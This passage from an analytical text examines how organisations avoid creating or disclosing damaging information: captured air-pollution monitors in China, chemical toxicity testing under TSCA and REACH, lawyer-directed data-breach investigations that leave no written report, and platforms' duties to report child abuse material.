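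Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, compared each city's purchases from the firm that ran its stations with its purchases from the other five firms. Among pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point from 2015 to 2018, the city signed a contract with the firm in about 12.5 per cent of quarters before the reform. After the reform, the rate for the assigned firm rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the others. The increase was concentrated in cities whose Communist Party secretary was still young enough to be promoted.

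Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3 to 5 per cent less pollution, depending on the measure, while satellite estimates showed no significant change. Officials' familiarity with a firm already working in their city could explain why it won more business there, but not why the ground and satellite readings diverged. Reported pollution also did not rise before the contracts, as it might have if the firms had been inflating readings to extort business.

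The satellite estimates are much less precise than the stations' readings and average the air over a 10-kilometre radius, so they could miss a real improvement in the streets around a station. But after a contract, penalties for air pollution became more common at factories 30 to 45 kilometres from a station and hardly changed at factories within 15 kilometres. A city that was really cleaning up the air around its stations would probably have punished nearby polluters more.

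Fisman and colleagues have no direct evidence of a bargain between a city and a firm, and they do not know how anyone lowered the readings. They suspect water spraying, because the stations sent their data automatically. Consistent with this, reported pollution dropped less in rainy periods, when spraying would achieve less.

If they are right, it was not enough for the central government to choose and pay the monitoring firms, because the cities could still offer them future business. Banning the firms from other contracts with the cities they monitored would have removed that temptation, but Fisman and colleagues speculate that it might also have deterred firms from bidding to run the stations.

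## Chemical makers and the duty to report toxicity findings

Economists used satellites to find pollution that air monitors had missed, but nothing comparable can show the result of a toxicity study that nobody ran. Outsiders can rarely trace a slow-developing cancer to one chemical, so its manufacturer is usually in the best position to investigate. US law requires manufacturers to report evidence of danger but does not require them to look for it for most industrial chemicals.

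### What companies must report

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 is the main US law on industrial chemicals. Section 8(e) requires any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA now interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* traces the duty to concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, citing vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

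The duty to report begins well before there is proof of harm. According to EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), companies should consider immediately reporting a significant increase in tumours in an animal study, even if they think other evidence outweighs it or that nobody is exposed. This gives EPA earlier warnings, but it also makes a study riskier for the company that pays for it, because the company may have to report a false alarm.

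Suppose a company that sells a solvent considers feeding it to rats for two years. If the treated rats develop significantly more tumours, the company has 30 days to tell EPA, but if it never runs the study, it has no result to report. EPA's guidance also covers information that a prudent company in the same position would be expected to have, but that standard fits existing results better than experiments nobody has done. The company might still learn of a danger in other ways, such as from sick workers.

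EPA received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. The agency now expects about 550 a year from about 35 companies. Nearly all come from large and medium-sized firms, mainly because they can afford the toxicity tests that produce most of the reports. EPA describes the duty's burden on most small firms as "effectively zero". Some large companies evidently keep testing despite the duty, and small ones may lack the money to test.

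A report can harm a company even if EPA does nothing with it, because reports that contain no confidential information go automatically onto a public website, where lawyers for injured people can read them. EPA itself may be slow to act. In October 2025, EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 reports, 920 of which it had flagged as high interest.

### When EPA could order tests

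Section 4 of TSCA lets EPA order companies to test their chemicals, but the original version made this difficult. EPA first had to find either that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that companies produced it in large quantities and people or the environment were substantially exposed to it. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate and that tests were necessary, and then issue a formal rule.

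EPA needed evidence of risk to order tests, but it often lacked that evidence for chemicals that had not been tested. It could instead order tests based on exposure, which avoided this problem but required facts about how people used the chemical. In 1987 a federal appeals court sent back one of EPA's test rules because the evidence of possible human exposure was limited.

Most of the roughly 72,000 chemicals on EPA's list had never been reviewed, because 62,000 were already on the market when the agency began reviewing new ones in 1979, according to *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. GAO found that the law's standards were so high that they had usually discouraged EPA from using its powers. By 1989, EPA had received complete test data for only six chemicals. Data on new chemicals were also sparse, because companies had to submit any safety tests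 they had but did not have to run any. Only about 17 per cent of their notices contained information on long-term effects, according to a 1983 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

A 2016 reform, the Lautenberg Act, let EPA require tests by order instead of by a formal rule. It also let EPA demand information it needs to review a new chemical or evaluate the risks of an existing one, without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous or that exposure is widespread (EPA, 2020). But a company with an untested chemical can still wait until EPA asks for information. Draft bills in Congress in early 2026 would mainly change how EPA reviews new chemicals and manages the risks of existing ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026).

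### How lawsuits can reward ignorance

In *Choosing Ignorance*, Wagner argues that injury lawsuits give companies a stronger reason not to test. Someone who blames a chemical for their cancer must prove that it can cause such a cancer and probably caused theirs. Some of the uncertainty is unavoidable, because researchers cannot ethically give people suspected poisons, and rats may react differently from people. Wagner calls the rest "preventable", meaning that ordinary tests could resolve it. Courts place both burdens on the injured person, who rarely has the money or time to run the missing tests.

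If a company's own tests find a danger and it keeps selling the product, plaintiffs' lawyers can use the study both to prove their case and to seek punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the company and deter similar conduct. Some states protect companies whose research met the best scientific standards of its time. But plaintiffs can often choose where to sue, and a jury may decide that the tests fell slightly short of those standards.

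Wagner thinks regulation can make the problem worse. A company that reports a bad result may have to run more tests or accept limits on sales, while a company with no results is likely to escape attention. The duty to report therefore gives companies another reason not to test, but repealing it would not remove the risk of lawsuits.

Wagner's main evidence that companies were not testing is a 1984 study by the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. The study estimated how many chemicals in each category had no toxicity information.

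| Type of chemical | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|
| Drugs and their ingredients | 25% |
| Pesticides and their ingredients | 38% |
| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 78% |
| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 76% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 82% |

Drugs and pesticides, which generally need tests before sale, had the fewest gaps in testing, so companies evidently could test when the law required it. Among the largely unregulated chemicals, companies had tested high-volume products no more often than low-volume ones. If cost were the only obstacle, they would probably have tested products more often when sales were high enough to pay for the tests.

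Wagner also studied 43 chemicals and found a correlation of 0.94 between the number of court cases about a chemical and the number of studies of its effects on groups of people. Research may lead to lawsuits, but lawsuits also prompt research, as happened with the morning sickness drug Bendectin. Wagner found no such relationship between court cases and long-term laboratory studies, although these are the kind of tests a manufacturer might run before selling a product.

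### Other reasons for not testing

Companies might have left most chemicals untested even if the law had never penalized them for knowing about hazards. By the mid-1990s, a cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million. Customers rarely rewarded a company for doing one, and competitors selling the same chemical could use the results for free. Many of the untested chemicals were on the market before section 8(e) took effect in 1977, so the duty to report cannot explain why nobody had tested them by then. Wagner concedes that these market failures matter and that there is "presently no way to prove" that liability rules cause companies to avoid learning of hazards.

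The industry could afford basic tests, and it agreed to run them once it came under enough pressure. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that "the simplest safety facts" were missing for most of the important chemicals sold in the United States. EPA and the industry's trade association confirmed the gap. Companies then agreed to test 2,800 major chemicals by 2004, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $700 million, or about $180,000 to $250,000 per chemical, according to the Fund's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*. The campaign had made the lack of data itself embarrassing, so companies had less to gain from staying ignorant.

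Some scholars expect liability to encourage research, as strict liability does in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Wagner replies that this reasoning holds only if victims can prove their cases without the company's research. The reply is less persuasive for rare diseases closely associated with one substance, because doctors may trace these diseases to a product without the manufacturer's help.

Failing to test can also anger a jury. Wagner describes verdicts against makers of silicone breast implants and attributes them partly to the companies' failure to test. Two-thirds of the verdicts included punitive damages. A company that expects this reaction has a reason to do at least some research, though it faces the risk only if a case reaches a jury.

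Wagner's proposed remedy would make this threat more predictable. If a company had not done minimal tests, courts would presume that its product caused the plaintiff's illness unless the company proved otherwise. A company that had tested comprehensively and found its product safe would be immune. Wagner again argued in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) that liability rules should make companies investigate what they have chosen not to learn, as well as disclose what they already know.

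### Searching old files for a fixed price

In 1991, EPA invited companies to review their old files, after recent enforcement cases suggested that some were wrongly dismissing reportable results. Companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law and that very high penalties discouraged them from auditing past studies. Models of self-auditing predict this reluctance.

EPA denied changing its interpretation but offered a one-time deal, the Compliance Audit Program. A company that registered would search its files and hand over any study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. EPA warned that it would pursue violations by companies that stayed out.

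The cap meant that a company paid nothing extra after its 167th ordinary study, so companies with the most late studies got the largest discount. The original agreement still had a serious drawback for companies, because it treated every late study as a violation of the law, and signing it might have helped people who were suing them. In April, EPA (1991) changed the terms on admitting violations and extended registration to 18 June.

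By 1996, EPA had settled with 123 companies, and the programme had brought in more than 10,000 studies. With penalties capped at $1 million per company, the companies together paid at most $123 million, probably far less than they would have owed under the usual rules. Later, Hewlett-Packard audited its facilities under a separate settlement that capped its penalties for the whole audit at $600,000. It submitted nine section 8(e) reports, each of which would otherwise have been a "million dollar" enforcement action, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*.

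The response shows that companies had many studies that EPA should have received earlier. Some may have hidden results they knew were reportable. Others may have forgotten a study, inherited it when they bought another firm, or sincerely misread the law. The total does not show how many studies fell into each group. It also does not show that lower fines alone persuaded companies to look, because EPA was threatening those that refused.

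The programme also weakens one of Wagner's claims. Wagner doubted that companies were doing much secret safety research, because those caught with damaging results had faced such severe consequences. But companies turned out to have thousands of unreported studies in their files, so some of the apparent gap in testing existed only because they had not disclosed their work. It is unclear how much, since the total does not distinguish two-year cancer studies from short tests for acute poisoning.

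A company that had never run toxicity studies had none to find in its old files and owed nothing, however dangerous its products were. The deal reduced the penalty for having withheld old results but did not reward new research. EPA's general Audit Policy, which followed in 1995, covers many other kinds of violation.

### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont did not report worrying results about PFOA, a chemical that, according to EPA (2013), it had used since 1951 in connection with Teflon products. In 1981, DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers at its plant in Washington, West Virginia, and learned that at least one had passed it to her fetus. It later found PFOA in local drinking water.

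In 2004, EPA accused the company of repeatedly failing to report such information between June 1981 and March 2001. The maximum penalty was $25,000 a day until early 1997 and $27,500 after that, so a single violation lasting the whole period could in theory have cost more than $180 million.

DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million, including a $10.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA* reported that the rest was for scientific and educational programmes. Seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e). EPA called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained.

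This was concealment, because DuPont had done the tests and kept the results from EPA. The company admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). Even if that was sincere, DuPont knew what it had found and misunderstood only its duty to report it.

The fine was small for a company of DuPont's size, but it penalized a company that had run tests. Other companies could have concluded from the case that they should report bad results promptly, or that they should avoid producing them, since a company that had never tested its workers' blood could not have faced the same charge.

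Lawsuits cost DuPont much more. Residents near the plant sued, and their settlement funded an independent panel of scientists, which by 2012 had linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,500 injury claims. DuPont's internal documents had helped the residents' lawyers, which is consistent with Wagner's argument. But the panel's research would have threatened even a company with no such documents. Few communities can get a settlement to pay for research on that scale, so a company might still have judged it safer not to test. It is unknown whether any company tested less after 2005.

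### No data, no market

The European Union gave companies less reason to remain ignorant. Its chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 and forbids companies to make or import most chemicals in quantities of one tonne or more a year unless they have registered them with safety data. The regulation's name for this principle is "no data, no market". REACH requires data before anyone has grounds for concern, whereas the US duty to report begins when a company obtains a worrying result.

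The requirements increase with the amount each company makes or imports, and each level adds to those below it.

| Tonnes a year | Main additional health and environmental data |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, short-term toxicity, effects on water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day animal study, screening for reproductive harm, short-term effects on fish |
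| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study, harm to developing fetuses, long-term effects on aquatic life |
| Over 1,000 | More extensive reproductive studies and, in some cases, a cancer study |

A company can avoid running some tests itself by sharing data with other registrants or arguing that results for a similar chemical apply to its own. For many older chemicals in the lowest band, it needs only physical and chemical data unless there are signs of danger, such as a computer model's prediction that the chemical may cause cancer. These exceptions save money and spare animals, but they also let companies justify skipping tests that might show harm.

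By the last major deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 chemicals. That year, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs the system, checked nearly 300 registrations and found important safety information missing from about three-quarters. ECHA tends to pick files it suspects, so the share among all registrations was probably lower. A broader German government review found that roughly a third of the files for the highest-volume chemicals did not meet requirements.

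Until 2016, companies could often get a registration number by filling in the required fields, because an automated check could not assess whether the contents were adequate. They could then sell the chemical while ECHA spent years checking the file and requesting missing studies. Some gaps exist because people honestly disagree about whether data on a similar chemical are good enough, or because companies want to avoid animal tests. But a company that expected a bad result had a reason to submit a weak argument for skipping the test and wait. In 2020, the EU raised the minimum share of registrations that ECHA must check from 5 to 20 per cent.

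REACH also leaves some of the original incentive to avoid testing. Companies must update their files when they learn of new risks, so those that have completed the required tests may still prefer not to run others.

The European Commission had promised to propose a revision by the end of 2025. The ideas under discussion included registrations that expire after ten years and a clearer power to revoke those with inadequate data. In September 2025, the Commission's internal review board gave a negative opinion on the assessment supporting the plan. The Commission missed its deadline, so the existing rules still applied at the start of 2026.

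## Data breaches and the investigations that leave no report

A company that finds an intruder in its computer network usually has to investigate, if only to get the intruder out, whereas a chemical company can avoid bad news by never running a study. But the breached company can still decide how far to investigate and how much to write down, and in the United States it often leaves those decisions to lawyers.

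### When the clock starts

Suppose a power company has customers in Europe and America and sells shares in New York. On Monday morning its security staff notice that an employee's account copied thousands of files overnight. The employee may have been working late, or a thief may have the password. Three laws could require a report, and their deadlines run from different moments.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, an organization must notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of "becoming aware" of it (JD Supra). It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring reports only of breaches likely to pose a high risk.

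The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, considers an organization "aware" once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data (*Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, 2023). The organization may investigate for a short period before the 72 hours start. If the power company confirms the theft at noon on Wednesday, it has until noon on Saturday to report it.

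A company could abuse this by taking a long time to become certain. The guidelines therefore require a prompt investigation, and under the GDPR itself, organizations should have measures that can establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. This amounts to a loosely worded duty to investigate. Tavares, in *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, called "aware" a bit vague and asked whether an organization must prove when it became aware or can simply state a date.

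The second rule, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The power company could know on Wednesday that a thief has its files and still need another week to judge what the theft will cost. If it decides on the following Tuesday that the incident is material, it has until the Monday after that to disclose it.

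To limit such delays, the SEC requires companies to judge materiality "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident". Its example of unreasonable delay is a board committee deliberately postponing its meeting on the question. The requirement applies only after discovery, so it does little about companies that are slow to discover incidents.

Banking groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the four-day rule. They objected, among other things, that public disclosure conflicts with requirements to report incidents confidentially, according to LexBlog. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) cited the petition the following April.

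The third rule is not yet in force. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022, companies in sectors such as energy, health care and finance will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. Reasonable belief is likely to come earlier than reasonable certainty. When the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed the detailed rule in 2024, it said that the preliminary analysis needed to form that belief should often take hours, not days.

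CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule and held public meetings in June 2026 to gather more comments (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The White House has not published the draft. The trigger could still change, since it was among the points that drew comments (*Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*).

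If nobody at the power company reads Monday's alert, the company is not certain there was a breach, has not discovered one and does not believe one happened. The US health data rules are stricter because they use constructive knowledge, which includes what an organization would have known if it had exercised reasonable diligence.

### The Capital One ruling

US state laws on breach notices require little detail. A company may have to tell customers that someone stole their data but not have to explain how the thief got in or which warnings its staff ignored. A fuller account exists only if the company commissions one, and people suing the company may then obtain it.

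Plaintiffs in American courts can usually demand relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with experts a lawyer hires to help give it. Work-product protection does the same for material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Companies therefore ask a lawyer to hire the investigators after a breach, hoping that one of these protections will apply.

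A 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One made that hope look less secure. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) recounts the case. In 2019 the bank discovered that someone had stolen the data of 100 million customers, including Social Security and bank account numbers. The next day it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to investigate at the lawyers' direction. Several months later Mandiant wrote a report with a timeline, an analysis of which defences had failed and a list of repairs. Mandiant sent it to Debevoise, which passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and some technical employees.

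Customers sued, and a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give them Mandiant's report. The court reasoned that business needs were the "driving force" behind the report. Capital One had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and technical staff and managers had received the findings. The bank could not show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without the prospect of a lawsuit.

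Lawyers could read the decision as a list of things to avoid, including hiring investigators who already know the network and giving their findings to the people who run it. But these are also sensible ways to fix a security problem.

### Investigations without reports

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyber incidents. The lawyers came from 70 per cent of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers. Recording made participants uncomfortable, so the researchers took notes instead and later sent participants the findings to check. They acknowledge that interviews can show how a practice works but not exactly how common it is.

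None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer said that about 75 per cent of investigations had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and that more than 75 per cent now produced none. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5 per cent of the time, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

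The reason someone avoided creating information is rarely this clear, but the lawyers stated theirs. One wanted to be able to tell plaintiffs who asked for a report, "I'm sorry, we don't have one." Several had changed their practice after a ruling made reports riskier to write.

Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report if an intruder had got past good security. They were less willing if the company had very poor security, had responded badly or was likely to be sued. The written record therefore tends to leave out the worst cases, much as the suspicious air monitors tended to miss the most polluted days.

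This is only partly strategic ignorance, because executives often hear the findings by telephone even when nobody writes them down. But lawyers also decide how far investigators look. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that they were wary of suggesting tests beyond those the lawyers had requested, since a few law firms supply much of their work. One lawyer praised response firms that "don't turn over every single rock". That restraint could save the client an unnecessary bill, or it could leave damaging facts undiscovered.

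The people who most need the findings may never receive them. Many lawyers limit discussion to a small group of decision-makers, and some ask technical employees to leave a call once they have answered the investigators' questions. Spoken advice is also less useful than a written report. One investigator said that nobody can read out a list of 7,000 internet addresses for a company to block. When employees leave, the company loses what they remember, and those who stay have no outside report to show managers when they ask for a larger security budget.

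Other companies also lose a chance to learn. Cyber insurers could compare many breaches to find out which defences work, but they almost never see written findings. After heavy losses in 2020, one underwriter's firm rewrote its approach to ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's files until the company pays. The underwriter said the changes came from personal understanding and "not from real data".

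### Fear of lawsuits and the duty to report

Lawyers said they avoided reports mainly because of lawsuits, so the study is weaker evidence about reporting duties than its findings might suggest. By the time a lawyer tells an investigator not to write a report, the company usually knows it has had a breach, and the time limit for giving notice may already have started. The company can send the required notice without documenting the causes, in which case the authorities learn of the breach but get little that would help prevent the next one.

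The two costs are connected, however, because a notice to customers also informs people who might sue. The expected cost of reporting therefore includes the cost of lawsuits, and a company that fears them has a reason to avoid confirming that it must send the notice. The interviews do not show how often companies act on that reason.

Some regulators made companies document more. Lawyers said they might request a report if a client had to satisfy a demanding regulator, and one described preparing a separate document to meet requirements under the GDPR or US health privacy law. Many lawyers saw less point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, because they thought it either lacked the staff to bring a case or punished companies even if they cooperated. A state insurance regulator could usually get information from breached insurers because it could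 threaten to revoke their licences.

The interviews also provide evidence against the broader claim that companies avoid looking for weaknesses. Most interviewees thought fear of lawsuits did little to discourage security reviews before a breach, although the effect should be strongest there because courts rarely protect those reviews from disclosure. In terms of the inequality used for the leaking tank, a review is valuable because it can prevent a breach, and its findings are unlikely to appear in court later.

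Even so, lawyers softened some of these reviews. One recalled responding to a terrible assessment by telling the consultants to "just keep this in draft form". Another said that particularly negative reports never reached the client. Such a client might still believe its defences were adequate. Some of the alarming language was probably salesmanship, since consultants can win more work by frightening a company.

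### Missing logs

An investigation also depends on the company's system logs from before it began, which automatically record events such as who signed in, which files they opened and how much data left the network. Logs take up storage, so companies delete them after a while, and some systems never record the relevant events.

Suppose an intruder spends 90 days inside the power company's network, and the company keeps logs for 30 days. Investigators can reconstruct only the last third of the intrusion. If the intruder copied the customer database in the first week, every trace of the copying may be gone. The company can then truthfully say it found no evidence that anyone took the data.

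Missing logs can help or hurt a company, depending on who has to prove what. The US health data rules put the burden of proof on the hospital, which will find it hard to rule out a breach without logs. Under a rule that requires a report only once the company is reasonably certain of a breach, missing logs may delay the report, at least if nobody can show that the intruder reached personal data.

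More evidence can disappear once an investigation starts. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that requests for information had to go through the lawyers to the client, and that short-lived evidence might be gone by the time an answer came back. The researchers write that companies and investigators are inconsistent in collecting logs and other forensic evidence, but they do not estimate how often a company cannot tell what an intruder took.

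It is also unclear how many companies keep few logs in order to know less. Plaintiffs can often obtain logs even when they cannot obtain the investigator's analysis, so a company that expects lawsuits has a motive to keep fewer. But logs also help it detect intruders and recover from attacks, and the cost of storage is enough to explain many short retention periods. The interviews provide no good evidence that companies chose those periods to avoid reports.

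The proposed CIRCIA rule deals with only part of the problem. It would require a company to preserve logs and other records of a reportable incident for at least two years, but not to create records it does not already have. Duties to preserve records of AI systems raise a similar issue.

### The case for confidentiality

Lawyers have reasonable arguments for keeping investigations private. Employees and consultants speak more frankly if they do not expect plaintiffs to read their words. One lawyer worried that companies would get fewer frank assessments without privilege, because a description of a company's weaknesses gives plaintiffs a "roadmap".

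First impressions can also be wrong. In one case, the chief executive concluded that an intruder had entered through the IT director's compromised computer, but timestamps later showed that the incident had begun before that computer was compromised. Some investigators go beyond the technical facts. A preliminary report accused one company of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", a phrase that plaintiffs would have wanted to quote whether or not it was fair.

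Written recommendations also create a risk. If an investigator lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, a later victim can argue that it ignored expert advice, even if the other six were too expensive or came from a standard list that did not suit the company.

These arguments justify protecting drafts and editing reports carefully. They are weaker reasons for having no final report, because investigators have had time to correct their early mistakes by the end. Having no report can also leave the technical staff uninformed, which does little to encourage candour.

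Schwarcz and colleagues also think lawyers exaggerate the danger. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and few lawsuits reach discovery. The law firms most committed to confidentiality tended to handle smaller incidents, which are less likely to lead to expensive litigation. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest these firms may be protecting their own business, since companies might let technical experts run the response if confidentiality did not depend on having a lawyer in charge. A lawsuit can still be very costly, so a bank with 100 million affected customers has more reason for caution than a small company.

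### Separating the report from the lawsuit

Earlier proposals, including one from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, would have created a privilege for cybersecurity work done before or after a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues object to covering work done before a breach because they found little sign that fear of disclosure was preventing it. Such a privilege would hide evidence of whether a company had taken reasonable precautions, and might lead it to route ordinary security work through consultants.

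They propose a narrower privilege that would begin with a breach and cover the response to it, including communications among the company's own technical staff, whether or not a lawyer was involved. The company could share its findings with insurers, regulators and business partners without losing the protection, so an insurer could insist on seeing a full report before paying a claim. They also suggest a rule of evidence to stop plaintiffs from using repairs made after a breach to prove that the earlier security was inadequate. US courts already apply a similar rule to repairs after physical accidents.

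On its own, this privilege would make it harder to hold careless companies responsible. The researchers would therefore also require more disclosure, for example by extending CIRCIA's reporting duties to all severe incidents. But a company would still choose what to examine, and as the researchers put it, "all analyses not run and data not collected are lost to time".

Their more ambitious proposal would take some of that choice away by having an independent firm or automatic software copy logs, files and disk images after a sufficiently serious breach. Plaintiffs could obtain the copies through discovery. Similarly, the payment card industry already requires a certified investigator to examine breaches of card data and share the results with its standards body. Companies might accept outside collection more readily if their own analysis stayed confidential. But the copying would begin only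 after someone had noticed the breach, and it could not recover logs that the company had already deleted or never kept.

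## Online platforms and child abuse material

An online platform can store images of child abuse for years without disruption to its business, so it has less need to investigate than a company with an intruder in its network. US law requires platforms to report the images they know about but expressly exempts them from having to search for others.

### A duty to report without a duty to look

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code applies to companies that offer the public email, messaging, social media, cloud storage and similar services. They must report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. Reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes them to the police. Under subsection (f), companies do not have to monitor their users or "affirmatively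 search, screen, or scan" for evidence of CSAM.

Platforms can be fined for knowingly failing to report child abuse material, but not for failing to look for it. For a service with at least 100 million monthly users, the fine is up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that, according to the legal reference site PolicyRisk.

Suppose a photo storage company with ten million customers compares every upload with a list of known abuse images. It may find thousands of matches, which it must report and preserve for a year. Without this check, it would usually learn of an image only when a customer or the police pointed it out.

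Many companies search for child abuse material anyway. Abuse images drive away users and advertisers, and reporting them carries less legal risk than reporting a chemical leak, because federal law largely protects companies from lawsuits over the reports themselves.

A wider duty can lead companies to look harder. In 2024 the REPORT Act required them to report child sex trafficking and online enticement (contacting a child online to commit a sexual offence). Platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Some of the increase was probably conduct that companies had noticed before but had no duty to report. But Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, told the Senate that its surge in enticement reports came partly from expanded detection. Law enforcement could not pursue many of the new reports,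 so the number of useful ones grew by less than the total.

### What the counts measure

The 2023 figures in the table come from NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024). Most of the 2025 figures come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, but those for Google and Apple come from the campaign group Heat Initiative (2026).

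| Company | Reports in 2023 | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 30.7 million | nearly 11 million |
| Google | 1.47 million | more than 1 million |
| Snapchat | 713,055 | about 752,000 |
| TikTok | 590,376 | more than 3.6 million |
| Discord | 339,412 | nearly 490,000 |
| Roblox | 13,316 | more than 65,000 |
| Apple | 267 | fewer than 300 |

Meta filed about 100,000 times as many reports as Apple in 2023, but that does not mean its services held 100,000 times as much abuse material. According to NCMEC's *Data Insights* (2025), report counts do not measure how common a crime is or how much of it occurs on a particular platform. They depend heavily on how hard companies search. Companies that scan widely usually compare hashes, short codes computed from images, with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material. NCMEC offers companies a list of more than 12 million such hashes, but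 only 78 companies had chosen to use it by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 of the more than 2,000 companies registered to report did so that year, though some of the others may have had nothing to find.

Changes in report totals over time are also hard to interpret. Meta's total fell by almost two-thirds in two years, partly because it began grouping copies of the same viral image into one report. Meta also introduced end-to-end encryption on Facebook Messenger, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The published totals do not show how much of the drop came from encryption. The NZ Herald contrasted the decline in reports with independent data showing that online abuse was increasing. In mid-2025 Meta scanned more of Instagram and sent NCMEC an influx of duplicates. TikTok's sixfold increase included many reports of content unrelated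 to child exploitation.

Product type also explains some, but not all, of the gap. Meta runs huge social networks on which strangers meet and share pictures, while Apple mostly stores its customers' own files and carries their private messages. But WhatsApp's messages are also encrypted, and it made 1.39 million reports in 2023, more than 5,000 times as many as Apple. WhatsApp can still scan profile pictures and act on complaints from users.

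Police records also suggest that Apple was missing a lot of abuse material. Police in England and Wales recorded 337 child abuse image offences involving Apple between April 2022 and March 2023, according to a British charity's figures in *Apple accused of vastly undercounting child sex abuse images* (Tom's Guide). That is more than Apple reported worldwide in 2023.

### Why Apple dropped its scanning plan

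In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its storage service, for known CSAM. The customer's own phone would compute a hash for each photo and compare it with a list of hashes of known material. Apple could inspect the matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches, and would then report any that its staff confirmed.

Privacy groups objected that a government could demand that other images, such as political ones, be added to the list. Researchers soon produced pairs of unrelated images with the same hash. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos.

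Apple's director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, explained the decision in a 2023 letter to Heat Initiative. He argued that scanning everyone's stored files would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to bulk surveillance, since a system built to find one kind of content could be used to find others.

These objections are to the search itself rather than to what it would find. Apple had also announced plans to scan and report, which suggests that avoiding reports was not its main aim. But its privacy argument does not apply to every way of learning about abuse. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), has repeatedly noted that some Apple services gave users no way to report child exploitation from within the service. A report button would need no scanning, and each complaint could give Apple actual knowledge of abuse.

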